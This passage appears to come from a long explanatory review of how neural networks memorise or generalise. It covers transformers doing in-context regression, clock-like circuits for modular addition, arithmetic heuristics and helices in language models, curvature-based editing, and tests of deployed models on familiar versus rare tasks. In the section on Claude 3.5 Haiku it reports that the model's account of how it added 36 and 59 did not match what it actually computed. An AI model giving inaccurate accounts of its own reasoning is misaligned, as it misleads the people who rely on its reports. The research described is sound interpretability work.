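On the largest coefficients, even averaging the labels of the three nearest pairs in the input was much more accurate than the transformer.

Naim and colleagues found that the networks' outputs had a limit. When they drew the inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5 in training, the largest possible label was 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. Given pairs from f(x) = 9x, the network's outputs followed the line up to about 30, then stayed there. For still larger inputs, the outputs became erratic. Naim and colleagues conjecture that the networks memorise the largest and smallest values in training and use them as limits.

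The limits may have a simpler cause. Transformers modelled on GPT-2 rescale their last internal list of numbers to a roughly fixed magnitude before a final linear layer turns it into an answer. Such a network can't output arbitrarily large numbers, whatever method it uses internally, and training doesn't require it to output values much above 30. If Naim and colleagues' networks had this step, we can learn little from the flat predictions about how the networks arrived at their answers below the limit.

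Training on a wider range raised the limits but made the networks less accurate on small values. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports the same failure in networks trained on polynomials. Their error was near zero when the test data resembled the training data and rose sharply when it didn't, while least squares stayed exact.

### Why a network would switch

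Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade-off between error and complexity. They describe a network's prediction as a mixture of the two methods,

p × (memorising prediction) + (1 − p) × (general prediction),

and give a formula for p after N training steps:

log(p/(1 − p)) = γN^(1−α)ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) log 2.

ΔL is how much lower the memorising method's error is than the general method's on the training problems. K_M and K_G are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the memorising and general methods, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing the code and data for each. The memorising method's list of vectors gets longer as M increases, while the general method's ridge formula doesn't. The numbers α, β and γ are fitted to the networks' predictions.

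Early in training, N is small, so complexity matters most and the network favours ridge regression. With more steps, the memorising method's lower error counts for more. For moderate values of M, a network therefore generalises first and memorises later, the reverse of grokking. In grokking, the general solution fits the training data as well as the memorised one does, whereas here memorising gives a lower training error. The formula predicted the regression networks' outputs with an average R² of 0.97 (1 would be perfect). Networks with wider layers memorised more, which the formula represents as a weaker penalty on complexity.

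This theory conflicts with one of Raventós and colleagues' conclusions. In their experiments, networks above the threshold kept getting closer to ridge regression, and training a small network four times as long didn't change the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues found that a network drifted slowly towards memorising even with many tasks, but they plotted that drift for a different problem, estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn. Under their formula, the time before a network switches to memorising grows faster than the number of tasks and can become practically infinite. The drift in regression could therefore be too slow to detect in any feasible experiment, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

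A good fit to the outputs doesn't show that a network contains two separate methods and averages them. In *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026) calculated the predictions of a trained layer of linear attention directly. Their method isn't fully rigorous, but they checked it with simulations. The training coefficients all lay in a shared subspace. The main part of the prediction comes from Σyᵢxᵢ, the same sum as in one gradient step, after the layer has removed everything outside that subspace. For example, if all the training functions had the form y = ax₁, the layer would answer roughly x₁ when given pairs from y = x₁ + x₂. Hill and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they restricted the coefficients.

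The rest of the prediction is noise left over from training. Part of this noise is smaller when a new problem resembles the training problems, so the layer is more accurate on such problems without recalling any particular training problem. Takanami and colleagues found that longer training sequences improve the main part of the prediction but can increase this noise on new problems. The same parameters therefore contain both a general procedure and traces of the particular training problems.

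A network may also memorise even when it has room for a more general method. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies sequences in which the probability of each symbol depends on the symbol before it. Part of the network summarises the sequence in a list of numbers. Even when this list was long enough to hold all the probabilities, the network tended to use it to identify which process from training had produced the sequence, and then retrieved that process's probabilities. Whether this part memorised or generalised depended on the length of the list and the number of different processes in training.

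### Computing regression over a limited range

Levesque's test compares how much a method stores with how many inputs it answers correctly. By this test, a transformer that predicts well for any new coefficients of ordinary size computes regression over that range. Hill et al. and Naim et al. are right that it doesn't run least squares as a statistician would, since least squares works for coefficients of any size.

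Some of the failures are also easy to repair without changing the network. If the coefficients are ten times too large for Naim and colleagues' 12-layer network, we can divide every label by 10, run the network and multiply its prediction by 10. Its squared error should then be at most about 5 instead of 73.5. For Hill and colleagues' network, we can rotate inputs from the ten unfamiliar directions into the ten familiar ones and keep the labels the same, which gives a problem of the kind the network solves well. Rotation doesn't help when the inputs vary in all 20 directions at once. Unlike least squares, these networks don't give equivalent answers when we scale or rotate the data.

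We can make these repairs without knowing the answer, using only the size of the labels or the directions of the inputs. The memorising method with slopes 0.5 and 2 would also predict correctly for pairs from y = x if we doubled their labels and halved its prediction, but we would already have to know that the slope was 1 to choose the factor of two.

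## Looking inside networks that add and recall

A transformer's answers can match those of ridge regression on thousands of problems without anyone knowing how it gets them. To find out, researchers have to examine the numbers the network computes between its input and output. They have had the most success with addition.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Long after it had learned the training pairs, the network began to answer almost all the other pairs correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

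Taking remainders makes the numbers behave like the hours on a clock, with 0 following 112. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. One of its clocks turns 14/113 of a full circle, or about 44.6°, for each unit. For 100 + 20, where the correct answer is 7, the steps are:

1. The first layer converts each number to the cosine and sine of its angle. Ignoring complete turns, 100 is at 140.2° and 20 is at 172.0°, which gives the pairs (−0.768, 0.640) and (−0.990, 0.139).
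2. The middle layers combine these numbers according to the rules cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v and sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v. The results, 0.672 and −0.741, are the cosine and sine of 312.2°, the sum of the two angles.
3. For every possible answer, the last layer computes the cosine of the difference between this angle and the answer's own angle. The angle for 7 is also 312.2°, so its cosine is 1, the highest possible.

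One clock can't clearly separate all the answers. Eight units turn it by 356.8°, almost a complete circle, so 15 gets a cosine of 0.998, close to the correct answer's 1. The network therefore uses five clocks, which turn 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a circle per unit, and adds up their cosines.

| Possible answer | Clock 14 | Clock 35 | Clock 41 | Clock 42 | Clock 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
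| 7 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 23 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer has a higher total than 23 does. (The table gives the clocks equal weight, while the trained network weights some of them more than others.)

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues approximated the network's scores for every answer to every pair, about 1.4 million numbers, with a weighted sum of the five cosines. They chose the five weights by least squares, and the sum explained 95% of the variance in the scores.

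They also used ablation, deleting part of the network's internal values and measuring the effect, and found that the network relies almost entirely on the five clocks. Deleting any one clock from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the clocks lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the clocks' cosines and sines from the last hidden layer raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

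Ablation also distinguishes recall from calculation on the training examples. For the first 1,400 training steps, the network's loss on these examples fell even with the clocks deleted, so it must have been recalling the answers. Over the next 8,000 steps, the intact network's training and test errors hardly changed, but deleting the clocks did more and more damage, because the network was starting to calculate the answers it had previously recalled.

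*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings produced different mechanisms for the same sums, so even a complete explanation of one network may not apply to another. The clocks also appear outside transformers that read symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. That analysis covers only the case in which each number always has the same picture.

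Until recently, networks that had learned multiplication looked much less orderly, because their internal values seemed to involve every possible frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the way researchers had ordered the numbers. Every non-zero remainder is a power of some fixed number, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. For remainders after division by 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which leaves 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, only a few frequencies stand out, and the network multiplies by adding the exponents on a circle. So researchers' earlier failure to find a rule was weak evidence that the networks didn't have one.

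### How language models add

A language model could have memorised every sum of two whole numbers below 100. There are 10,000 such sums with 199 possible answers, so storing them takes about 76,000 bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues estimated, about 21,000 parameters would be enough. GPT-J, an open model that several of these studies use, has 6 billion. Researchers therefore can't rule out a lookup table by its size and have to look inside the models.

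Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined GPT-J and three other language models. They used activation patching: they ran a model on one problem, such as 226 − 68, but replaced the output of one component with its output for a different problem. If the model's answer changed, the component mattered. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough for problems with a given operator. (A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer computes, and it is active when that number is large.)

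Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the problem. One, for example, is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number is within a certain range. Each neuron adds a little to the scores of some answers, and the model gives the answer with the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither memorised sums nor a robust algorithm.

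They then switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems that fitted the type's pattern dropped by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems usually dropped less. The model still answered many of the problems that fitted the pattern correctly because neurons of other types supported the same answer. When it did make mistakes, it had enough relevant neurons, but together they supported the correct answer slightly less.

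The patterns are too broad to be memories of individual sums, since about 26,000 subtractions with numbers up to 1,000 have an answer between 150 and 180. But the classification depends on categories the researchers defined by looking at plots, and they counted a neuron as a match if it overlapped with a category by more than 60%. They also point out that these models process a number such as 226 as a single token, so models that process one digit at a time may work differently.

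Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something closer to the clocks in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. These models represent a number as a helix, which combines positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 with a value that increases steadily with the number. To add 36 and 59, the position on the period-10 circle moves 9 steps from 6 to 5, and the position on the period-100 circle moves 59 steps from 36 to 95.

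They found the helix by linear regression, with the number itself and the sines and cosines as features. To test whether GPT-J uses it, they gave the model a problem with the wrong first number and replaced its internal representation of that number with the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the right answer's score by up to 7.21. The increase was up to 8.34 with the model's own representation of the right number, and up to 3.09 with a polynomial that had as many terms as the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order didn't work, so the effect wasn't just due to the formula's flexibility.

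According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention copies both helices to the last token of the problem, the middle layers build the helix for the sum, and the later layers turn this helix into an answer. They couldn't isolate the addition itself, the calculation that combines the two helices into one, but they suspect it uses trigonometric identities. The helix for the sum had a smaller effect in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, than in the other two.

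*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* also reports periodic features but describes a different division of work, in which attention mostly determines properties such as whether the answer is odd or even, and the other layers mostly determine its approximate size.

The heuristics and the helix are partly two descriptions of the same thing. A neuron that is active when the answer is odd follows a simple rule, and it also reads a circle with period 2. The two accounts differ on whether the model first forms a single representation of the sum that later neurons read, or reaches the answer only by adding up many separate patterns. The patching experiments favour a single representation in GPT-J. But each method can find only the kind of pattern it was designed to detect, such as a category of neuron or a sine wave, so an explanation that fits well may still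 be incomplete.

### A digit table inside a procedure

Lindsey and colleagues (2025, *Transformer Circuits Thread*) traced how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. They broke the model's activity down into features (patterns of activity that recur across many texts) and estimated how strongly each one influenced the next.

The researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit exactly. Features for a first number ending in 6 and a second number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model combines a sum near 92 with a last digit of 5 and answers 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding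 the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This description was wrong, because the model had used the same two paths as before.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a table of digit sums, and Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as having memorised that table. But the feature is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, it was active just before the year of publication, which the model has to predict. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

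Whether the table counts as memorisation depends on what we want to explain. The model may get from 6 and 9 to a last digit of 5 by recall, but the table is only one part of the procedure that gets it from 36 and 59 to 95. The entry for 6 and 9 is useful for 200 of the 10,000 sums of numbers below 100, as well as for dates and accounts. It isn't specific to any training example, and deleting a single text that contained 36 + 59 would probably not affect it. People who add on paper also know the digit sums by heart, and Levesque counted what they do as adding.

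Even the digit sum may not be a stored fact. The model could calculate it as if on a ten-hour clock, where moving 9 hours on from 6 gives 5 and the same rule works for every pair of digits. The features show that the model represents the combination of 6 and 9, but other internal steps could have calculated the result.

The evidence also comes from tracing a few prompts. We don't know how often the model adds this way. Lindsey and colleagues also leave open how it detects that a journal reference requires addition and how it identifies the numbers to add.

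### What there is to find in pure recall

Addition has a rule that researchers can look for. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind studied a task that mostly lacks one, naming the sport an athlete plays. The language model Pythia 2.8B could do this for 1,500 real athletes. The team used ablation to narrow the lookup to five layers with about 50,000 neurons, which took the parts of an athlete's name and produced the sport. They couldn't explain how those layers did it.

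The team then argued that a full explanation of the usual kind might not exist. They defined a pure memorisation task as one where knowing some of the answers doesn't help with the others, apart from showing which answers are common. For example, knowing LeBron James's team doesn't tell us Donovan Mitchell's. They distinguished features of a single example, such as being Michael Jordan, from those that many examples share, such as having the first name George. In a pure memorisation task, no shared feature of the inputs helps to predict the output. The steps between the name and the sport therefore can't consist of useful general categories, unlike the steps between 36 + 59 and 95.

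We can always describe such a network as a sum of lookup tables. For a fixed list of inputs, each neuron's table lists its output for every input. A neuron might give 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge. Each layer adds up weighted versions of these tables, and so does the final output.

The least-squares line can also be described as a sum of tables on its five training inputs. Its intercept gives the table 2.2, 2.2, 2.2, 2.2, 2.2, its slope term gives 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4, 3.0, and their sum is 2.8, 3.4, 4.0, 4.6, 5.2. As with the weighted sum of labels, this description is correct whatever the model does, so it isn't evidence of recall. Google DeepMind's team make the same point about networks that generalise, but those networks may also have a shorter description. In the network that adds on a circle, each neuron's table has 12,769 entries, but for most neurons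 a simple formula with the sine and cosine of one clock gives nearly the same numbers. A neuron that stores arbitrary facts may have no description shorter than its table.

The argument does not rule out understanding how a network stores and finds its facts. Yang and Yang's network is an extreme example. It recalls arbitrary labels by unpacking two large integers and comparing digits, and we can follow every step. These steps are a mechanism, even though none of them depends on general properties of the facts. The Google DeepMind team also consider this kind of structure, suggesting, for instance, that each neuron might be a weak guess about the sport and that the network adds up many such guesses. They know of no efficient way to search through all the possible arrangements.

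Recalling real facts is also rarely a pure memorisation task. The team describe an intermediate kind of task, memorisation with rules of thumb, such as forming English plurals by adding an "s" and remembering exceptions like "children". The last part of an athlete's name gives some information about the sport, and a model might also use the name's likely country of origin. The team chose athletes because such clues seemed too weak to explain the model's accuracy. If the model does use them, they could still explain part of what looks like lookup.

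The multiplication networks are a reason for caution here too. With the athletes, the task itself gives reason to expect no rule, since nobody knows one that gives a person's sport from their name. But when a task might have a rule, failing to find one in the network doesn't show that the network is recalling its answers.

### Removing weights that few examples use

Researchers can try to delete memories in general, rather than explain one, and see which abilities disappear. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at the company Goodfire did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Curvature here means how sharply a model's loss rises when we move its parameters in some direction away from a minimum.

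Linear regression shows why curvature is related to memorisation. Suppose 1,000 training examples contain a common feature with coefficient 2, and one of them also contains a rare feature with coefficient 3. Each feature has the value 1 when present, so the model predicts 5 for the unusual example and 2 for the others, and it fits every label. Changing the common coefficient by 0.1 changes all 1,000 predictions and raises the sum of squared errors by 10. Changing the rare coefficient by 0.1 changes only one prediction and raises the sum by 0.01, so the curvature for the rare coefficient is much lower. If we set that coefficient to zero because of its low curvature, the prediction for the unusual example falls from 5 to 2 and the other 999 predictions stay the same.

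Earlier studies had associated memorised examples with high curvature, because a small change to the parameters can spoil a model's answer on such an example. Merullo and colleagues instead average over many examples. Different memorised examples depend on different directions in parameter space, so each of these directions has little effect on the average loss compared with a direction that many examples depend on.

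A network has too many parameters for the curvature to be calculated exactly, so the researchers estimated it. For each weight matrix they edited, they recorded its inputs and the gradients coming back over about 20 million tokens of text, and used these to estimate the curvature in different directions. They then split the matrix into components, kept those with the highest curvature and set the rest to zero. Estimating the curvature didn't require knowing which texts the model had memorised, but the researchers used a small set of memorised texts to decide which layers to edit and how much to remove.

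Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* reports that the edited language model kept only 3% to 16% of its original accuracy on tests of pure memorisation. The edit also suppressed historical quotations that the researchers hadn't used in preparing it. Logical reasoning stayed the same or improved slightly. Arithmetic and recall of facts without a source text got worse, but less than recitation did. In one word problem, the edited model set out the reasoning correctly and made a mistake only in the final calculation.

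The researchers also trained image classifiers with random labels on 10% of the images.

| Result for the image classifier | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Random training labels reproduced | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| Correct class given for those same images | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67% | 71.7% |

This is good evidence that the edit removes memorised labels and that the network had kept enough general information to classify most of the affected images correctly.

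The results for arithmetic are harder to interpret. The model may have memorised individual sums, but it might instead use a general procedure, such as a digit table or a set of clocks, that occupies directions ordinary text rarely uses. The method could pick out either, because it finds parameters that matter to few examples. Merullo and colleagues therefore call these directions specialised, whether or not the model has memorised the particular problems. Accuracy on arithmetic may also fall further because the answers have to be exact. Slight damage can produce a wrong digit even when it would not change which of two conclusions the model chooses.

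Goodfire acknowledges that the edit can be heavy-handed and that some memorised texts may survive it. Deleting the rare coefficient in the linear example has another drawback, because that coefficient might have been correct and useful for the next example with the same feature.

### Right answers beneath memorised wrong ones

In the image classifier, the correct class often reappeared once the memorised label was gone. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, looked for the correct answer while the wrong one was still memorised. They trained a small four-layer transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had random wrong answers. For instance, the training data gave 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the correct one, so the network couldn't get any part of it by adding.

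The network first learned to add. After 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct sum for nearly all the problems with wrong labels, although the training data never included those sums as labels. At about step 5,000, it began to give the wrong labels instead, and it eventually reproduced almost all of them while still adding new numbers correctly.

Du and colleagues applied the network's final step to its internal values after each layer, which gives the answer the network would produce if it stopped there. They looked only at the first digit of the answer. On problems with memorised wrong labels, the second-to-last layer gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10%. After the last layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%. The network had often computed the correct digit before replacing it. The method needs no extra training. This matters because a classifier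 trained to read off the digit could have learned to predict it from the first digits of the two numbers.

The replacement came from small changes to neurons that the network already used for adding. One neuron was active for sums from 2,000 to 4,000 and from 7,000 to 9,000. The correct answer to 3536 + 4028 is 7564, but the training label was 6108. After the network memorised this label, the neuron's value for the problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its response to most other problems stayed much the same. When the researchers restored the neurons' earlier values in the higher layers, the network lost most of its memorised answers but could still add.

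The five-point model with 20,000 extra random features also combines a rule with stored corrections. For the training example (1, 2), its straight-line part gives 3.0, and the extra features add −1.0 to produce the label 2. The output is a memorised label, but the model still computes the line's value to produce it. Describing either model's answer as only memorised or only computed would therefore be incomplete.

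The transformer might still have made its correction without using the correct sum it had calculated. Du and colleagues tested this possibility with a second network, which answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer correctly, it had to work out that the mentor was Drew and then recall that Drew had a crush on Helen. For some questions, the training data gave a randomly chosen wrong name. A network that had stored that name with the question wouldn't need to identify Drew. But when the researchers removed the information about Drew from the network's internal values, it became less likely to give the memorised wrong name. Recall of the wrong answers therefore depended partly on the steps that led to the right ones.

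These networks were small and trained from scratch, and only a few per cent of their examples had wrong labels. With enough random labels, a network would have no reliable rule to build on. Large language models may store long passages differently from single wrong answers, and the experiments didn't test that.

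## Testing deployed language models on familiar and altered problems

Users can test a deployed language model for memorisation by changing the questions, even though they usually can't retrain the model, read its training data or examine its parameters. Researchers alter a familiar problem so that the method still works but a remembered answer doesn't help, then compare the model's accuracy on the two versions. In the same way, asking a child for 17 × 8 tests whether the child can multiply or has only memorised that 7 × 8 is 56. A fair comparison needs versions that are equally hard, however, and 17 × 8 takes a few more steps than 7 × 8.

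### A common formula and a rare one

The formula (9/5)x + 32 converts temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Texts for international readers often give both temperatures, so a language model's training data contains many inputs of this formula next to their outputs. The formula (7/5)x + 31 uses the same steps, a multiplication and an addition, but it has no special use and people rarely write down its values.

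McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked two OpenAI models to apply both formulas to the same numbers. GPT-4 was right 33% of the time with the common formula and never with the rare one. For x = 328, it correctly gave 622.4 with the common formula but answered 457.6 instead of 490.2 with the rare one. The common formula's outputs might have been easier to produce just because those numbers appear more often in text, so the researchers also chose inputs that gave both formulas the same outputs. GPT-4 then scored 44% with the common formula and 0% with the rare one, and the older GPT-3.5 scored 60% and 1%.

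A model would produce this pattern if it had memorised pairs of temperatures or if it had learned to calculate this one formula. To make recall less likely, McCoy and colleagues also tested inputs above 500 that weren't multiples of 10. In a sample of web text, these limits excluded 99.8% of the passages that gave a temperature in both units. Both models did much better when the prompt mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit than when it only gave the formula. The researchers conclude that the models either had a general ability that was easier to use when the prompt mentioned temperature, or had memorised enough pairs to include some of these rare ones. They couldn't rule out memorisation. Adding an uninformative sentence to the prompt also helped, though less, so part of the improvement may have had nothing to do with temperature.

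The wrong answers give a further clue. When the prompt didn't mention temperature, GPT-4 gave these answers for three of the inputs:

| Input | Correct answer | GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 558 | 1036.4 | 1046.4 |
| 842 | 1547.6 | 1517.6 |
| 977 | 1790.6 | 1750.6 |

Only the tens digit is wrong in each case. If the model had recalled the entry for a nearby temperature, its answer would be the conversion of some other whole number of degrees Celsius. None of the wrong answers is; 1046.4 °F, for example, is about 563.6 °C. The errors look more like slips in a calculation than recall of the wrong entry. Three examples are too few to be sure, though, and the model may have recalled parts of the calculation.

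### Why rare tasks can be harder without recall

GPT-4 showed similar differences on other tasks in the same study, including decoding sentences in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet.

| Task | First version | Second version | Accuracy on the first | Accuracy on the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode shifted letters | shift of 1 | shift of 2 | 82% | 2% |
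| Join letters from a list of words | first letters | second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Sort words | alphabetical order | reverse order | 80% | 32% |
| Sort numbers | ascending order | descending order | 82% | 80% |

In the first three rows, the first version is much more common in web text than the second. In the last row, people mention both versions about equally often, and GPT-4 did about equally well on them. So reversing an order is not always hard for the model, which supports the explanation that practice with the task matters.

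But GPT-4 can't have stored the coded form of every sentence it decoded, because there are far too many. It must have used some method that worked on new sentences, even if that method only replaced familiar pieces of text. The method worked for many sentences but very few shifts, so whether we call it general depends on whether we vary the sentence or the shift.

A method that computes its answers can also be less accurate on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the true function is a straight line and the labels of the five points have noise with variance σ². The expected squared distance between the least-squares line and the true line is then 0.2σ² at x = 3, in the middle of the data, and 1.1σ² at x = 6. The formula is the same at both inputs, but its coefficients are estimates, and an error in the slope changes the prediction more further from the middle. A language model that learned a procedure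 from a few examples could likewise carry it out less accurately on unfamiliar problems.

McCoy and colleagues also found that accuracy depended on how likely the correct answer was as a piece of English. With a shift of 13, which people often use online to hide spoilers, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of improbable ones. In one case the coded sentence said that names "were chanted for security reasons", and the model changed "chanted" to "changed". We can explain this with Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an output given the input is proportional to

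P(input | output) × P(output).

If the model decoded perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong sentence and the second wouldn't matter. When decoding is uncertain, the second factor favours ordinary sentences. Ridge regression is similarly biased towards small slopes. Both calculations combine the evidence with a prior expectation about the answer, so a preference for likely answers isn't by itself a sign of recall.

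Recall should instead make accuracy depend on how familiar the *input* is. In a later version of the study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped…*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked five models for the birthdays of public figures, which nobody can work out from a name. All five did much better with names that appear more often in text. On most of the other tasks, the familiarity of the input had little or no effect, which is some evidence that the models weren't relying on stored input-output pairs for those tasks. An exception was putting sentences into the shift-13 code. GPT-4 scored 21% on ordinary sentences and 11% on improbable ones, and the researchers suspect that it had memorised the coded forms of particular words.

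### Later models

The scores above are out of date, because GPT-4 is now several generations old. Results for the two formulas also varied among the five models in the 2024 version. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 did significantly better with the Celsius formula. Meta's Llama 3 did only slightly better, by an amount that could be due to chance, and Google's Gemini 1.0 did poorly with both. McCoy and colleagues stress that they claim only that rare tasks are harder for language models, not that the models can't do them. They mostly asked for an answer without any working. When they let GPT-4 work through shifted sentences step by step, its accuracy rose, but the common shifts remained easier.

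OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested it on common and rare versions of five tasks. It scored about the same on both versions of every task. For the linear task, it also used almost the same number of reasoning tokens on the two formulas. So the most striking difference in the 2023 results had disappeared within about a year.

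Scores near 100% can hide a difference in difficulty, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. They asked o1 to sort words that all began with "i" and to decode improbable sentences. It again did better on the common versions. When joining letters, it was 100% accurate with first letters and 99.9% accurate with second letters, but it used far more tokens for second letters. The extra tokens are consistent with a general method that needs more steps or checking on unfamiliar tasks, whereas a model that could only recall answers would gain little from them.

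Instructions can also reduce the gap. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way of generating prompts that explain how to solve a type of task. On shifted sentences, these prompts helped language models more with rare shifts than with common ones, possibly because they explained what to do when a shift passes the end of the alphabet. With a shift of 10, the prompts helped one model but made another worse. Still, if explaining the method is enough to raise a model's score, its earlier failure didn't show that it could only recall.

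### Regression with the names hidden

Like the small transformers trained for that purpose, a language model can do regression on examples in its prompt. Unlike their training data, its training text may contain information about the quantities involved, or even the dataset itself. In *Learning vs Retrieval*, Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2025) tried to distinguish what a model already knows from what it learns from the examples.

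Researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B three prediction problems: the price of a used car, a person's medical insurance costs, and an Indian student's chance of admission to a graduate programme. Each prompt contained 10, 30 or 100 examples with up to three features. One version named the features, such as a car's mileage. Another called them "Feature 1", "Feature 2" and so on, and called the answer "Output". A third kept the real names but replaced the outputs in the examples with random numbers. The researchers also tested a prompt with no examples, which gave only the real names and the average and spread of the outputs.

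Random outputs gave the worst predictions, and more examples made them worse. The models were therefore using the outputs in the prompt, since random outputs would not have affected a model that relied only on its training. With the true outputs and hidden names, the models did better than a rule that always predicts the average. Showing the real feature names improved the predictions further, most of all with 10 examples and hardly at all with 100. With unrelated names, such as "Married" for a feature that recorded whether a person smoked, the models did no better than with hidden names.

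We can produce the same pattern with the five points. Suppose we know beforehand that y usually rises by about 1 for each unit of x. We could then replace the ridge penalty, which pulls the slope towards 0, with a penalty of twice the squared difference between the slope and 1. The slope becomes 0.67 and the prediction at x = 6 becomes 6.0, compared with 5.5 for ridge regression. If we had ten copies of each point, the prediction would be 5.82 with the new penalty and 5.76 with ridge regression. Prior information matters less as the number of examples grows, and hardly at all when there are many.

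Nafar and colleagues call the use of such information "knowledge retrieval", but a model can do this without having memorised particular training examples. A model that has learned from thousands of texts that smokers pay more for insurance can apply this general fact to a person it has never read about. With 10 or 30 examples and named features, the language models generally predicted better than ridge regression, which had only the numbers.

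The researchers also suspect that the models had seen some of the data, even when the prompt hid the names. Adding features to the prompt helped the language models more than it helped ridge regression, and the improvement didn't match how important each feature was. This didn't happen with the admissions data, which the models were least likely to have seen. However, the three admissions features were highly correlated, so extra features would have added little even if the models had seen that data. The suspicion is reasonable, but for this reason the comparison doesn't confirm it.

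### Contaminated and reworded benchmarks

Contamination is the presence of a test's problems or answers in a model's training data. Developers often don't publish that data, so outsiders can rarely check for contamination directly. An OpenAI audit in February 2026 found that models had seen some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability. Contamination is a reason to distrust a score, but it doesn't tell us how the model got its answer, because a model may still work out a problem it has seen.

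In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memorisation in eight open programming models on 19 benchmarks. They reworded each problem, or renamed the variables in its code, in five increasingly strong steps that left the task the same for a person. They asked for three answers at each step and measured a model's sensitivity as its largest drop in performance from one step to the next. They reasoned that a memorised answer depends on the familiar wording, so small changes should make the model fail abruptly.

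StarCoder had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on the APPS benchmark, far above the other models' scores. This is a useful check on the method because StarCoder's training data included APPS. But the data also included the CodeContest benchmark, where StarCoder's sensitivity was much lower. So either StarCoder had learned to solve the CodeContest problems without depending on their wording, or the method failed to detect what StarCoder had memorised.

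Sensitivity was also low on two benchmarks that many researchers suspected of contamination. It was between 0.2 and 0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of bugs in real programs, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other tests of bug repair. It was below 0.1 on CVEFixes, which contains known security flaws. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have generalised from these data. Another explanation they mention is that a model that has seen many copies of a problem may recall the answer even when the wording changes a little.

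The five-point models show why low sensitivity is weak evidence. Suppose we change the input from 5 to 5.1:

| Model | Output at 5 | Output at 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 5 | none |
| Nearest neighbour | 5 | 5 |
| Least-squares line | 5.2 | 5.26 |
| Fourth-degree polynomial | 5 | 5.51 |

The lookup table fails immediately, as the hypothesis predicts. But the nearest-neighbour rule's output changes least, even though it is always a stored label, while the fitted line's output changes slightly because it is calculated. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a problem would also have a sensitivity of zero.

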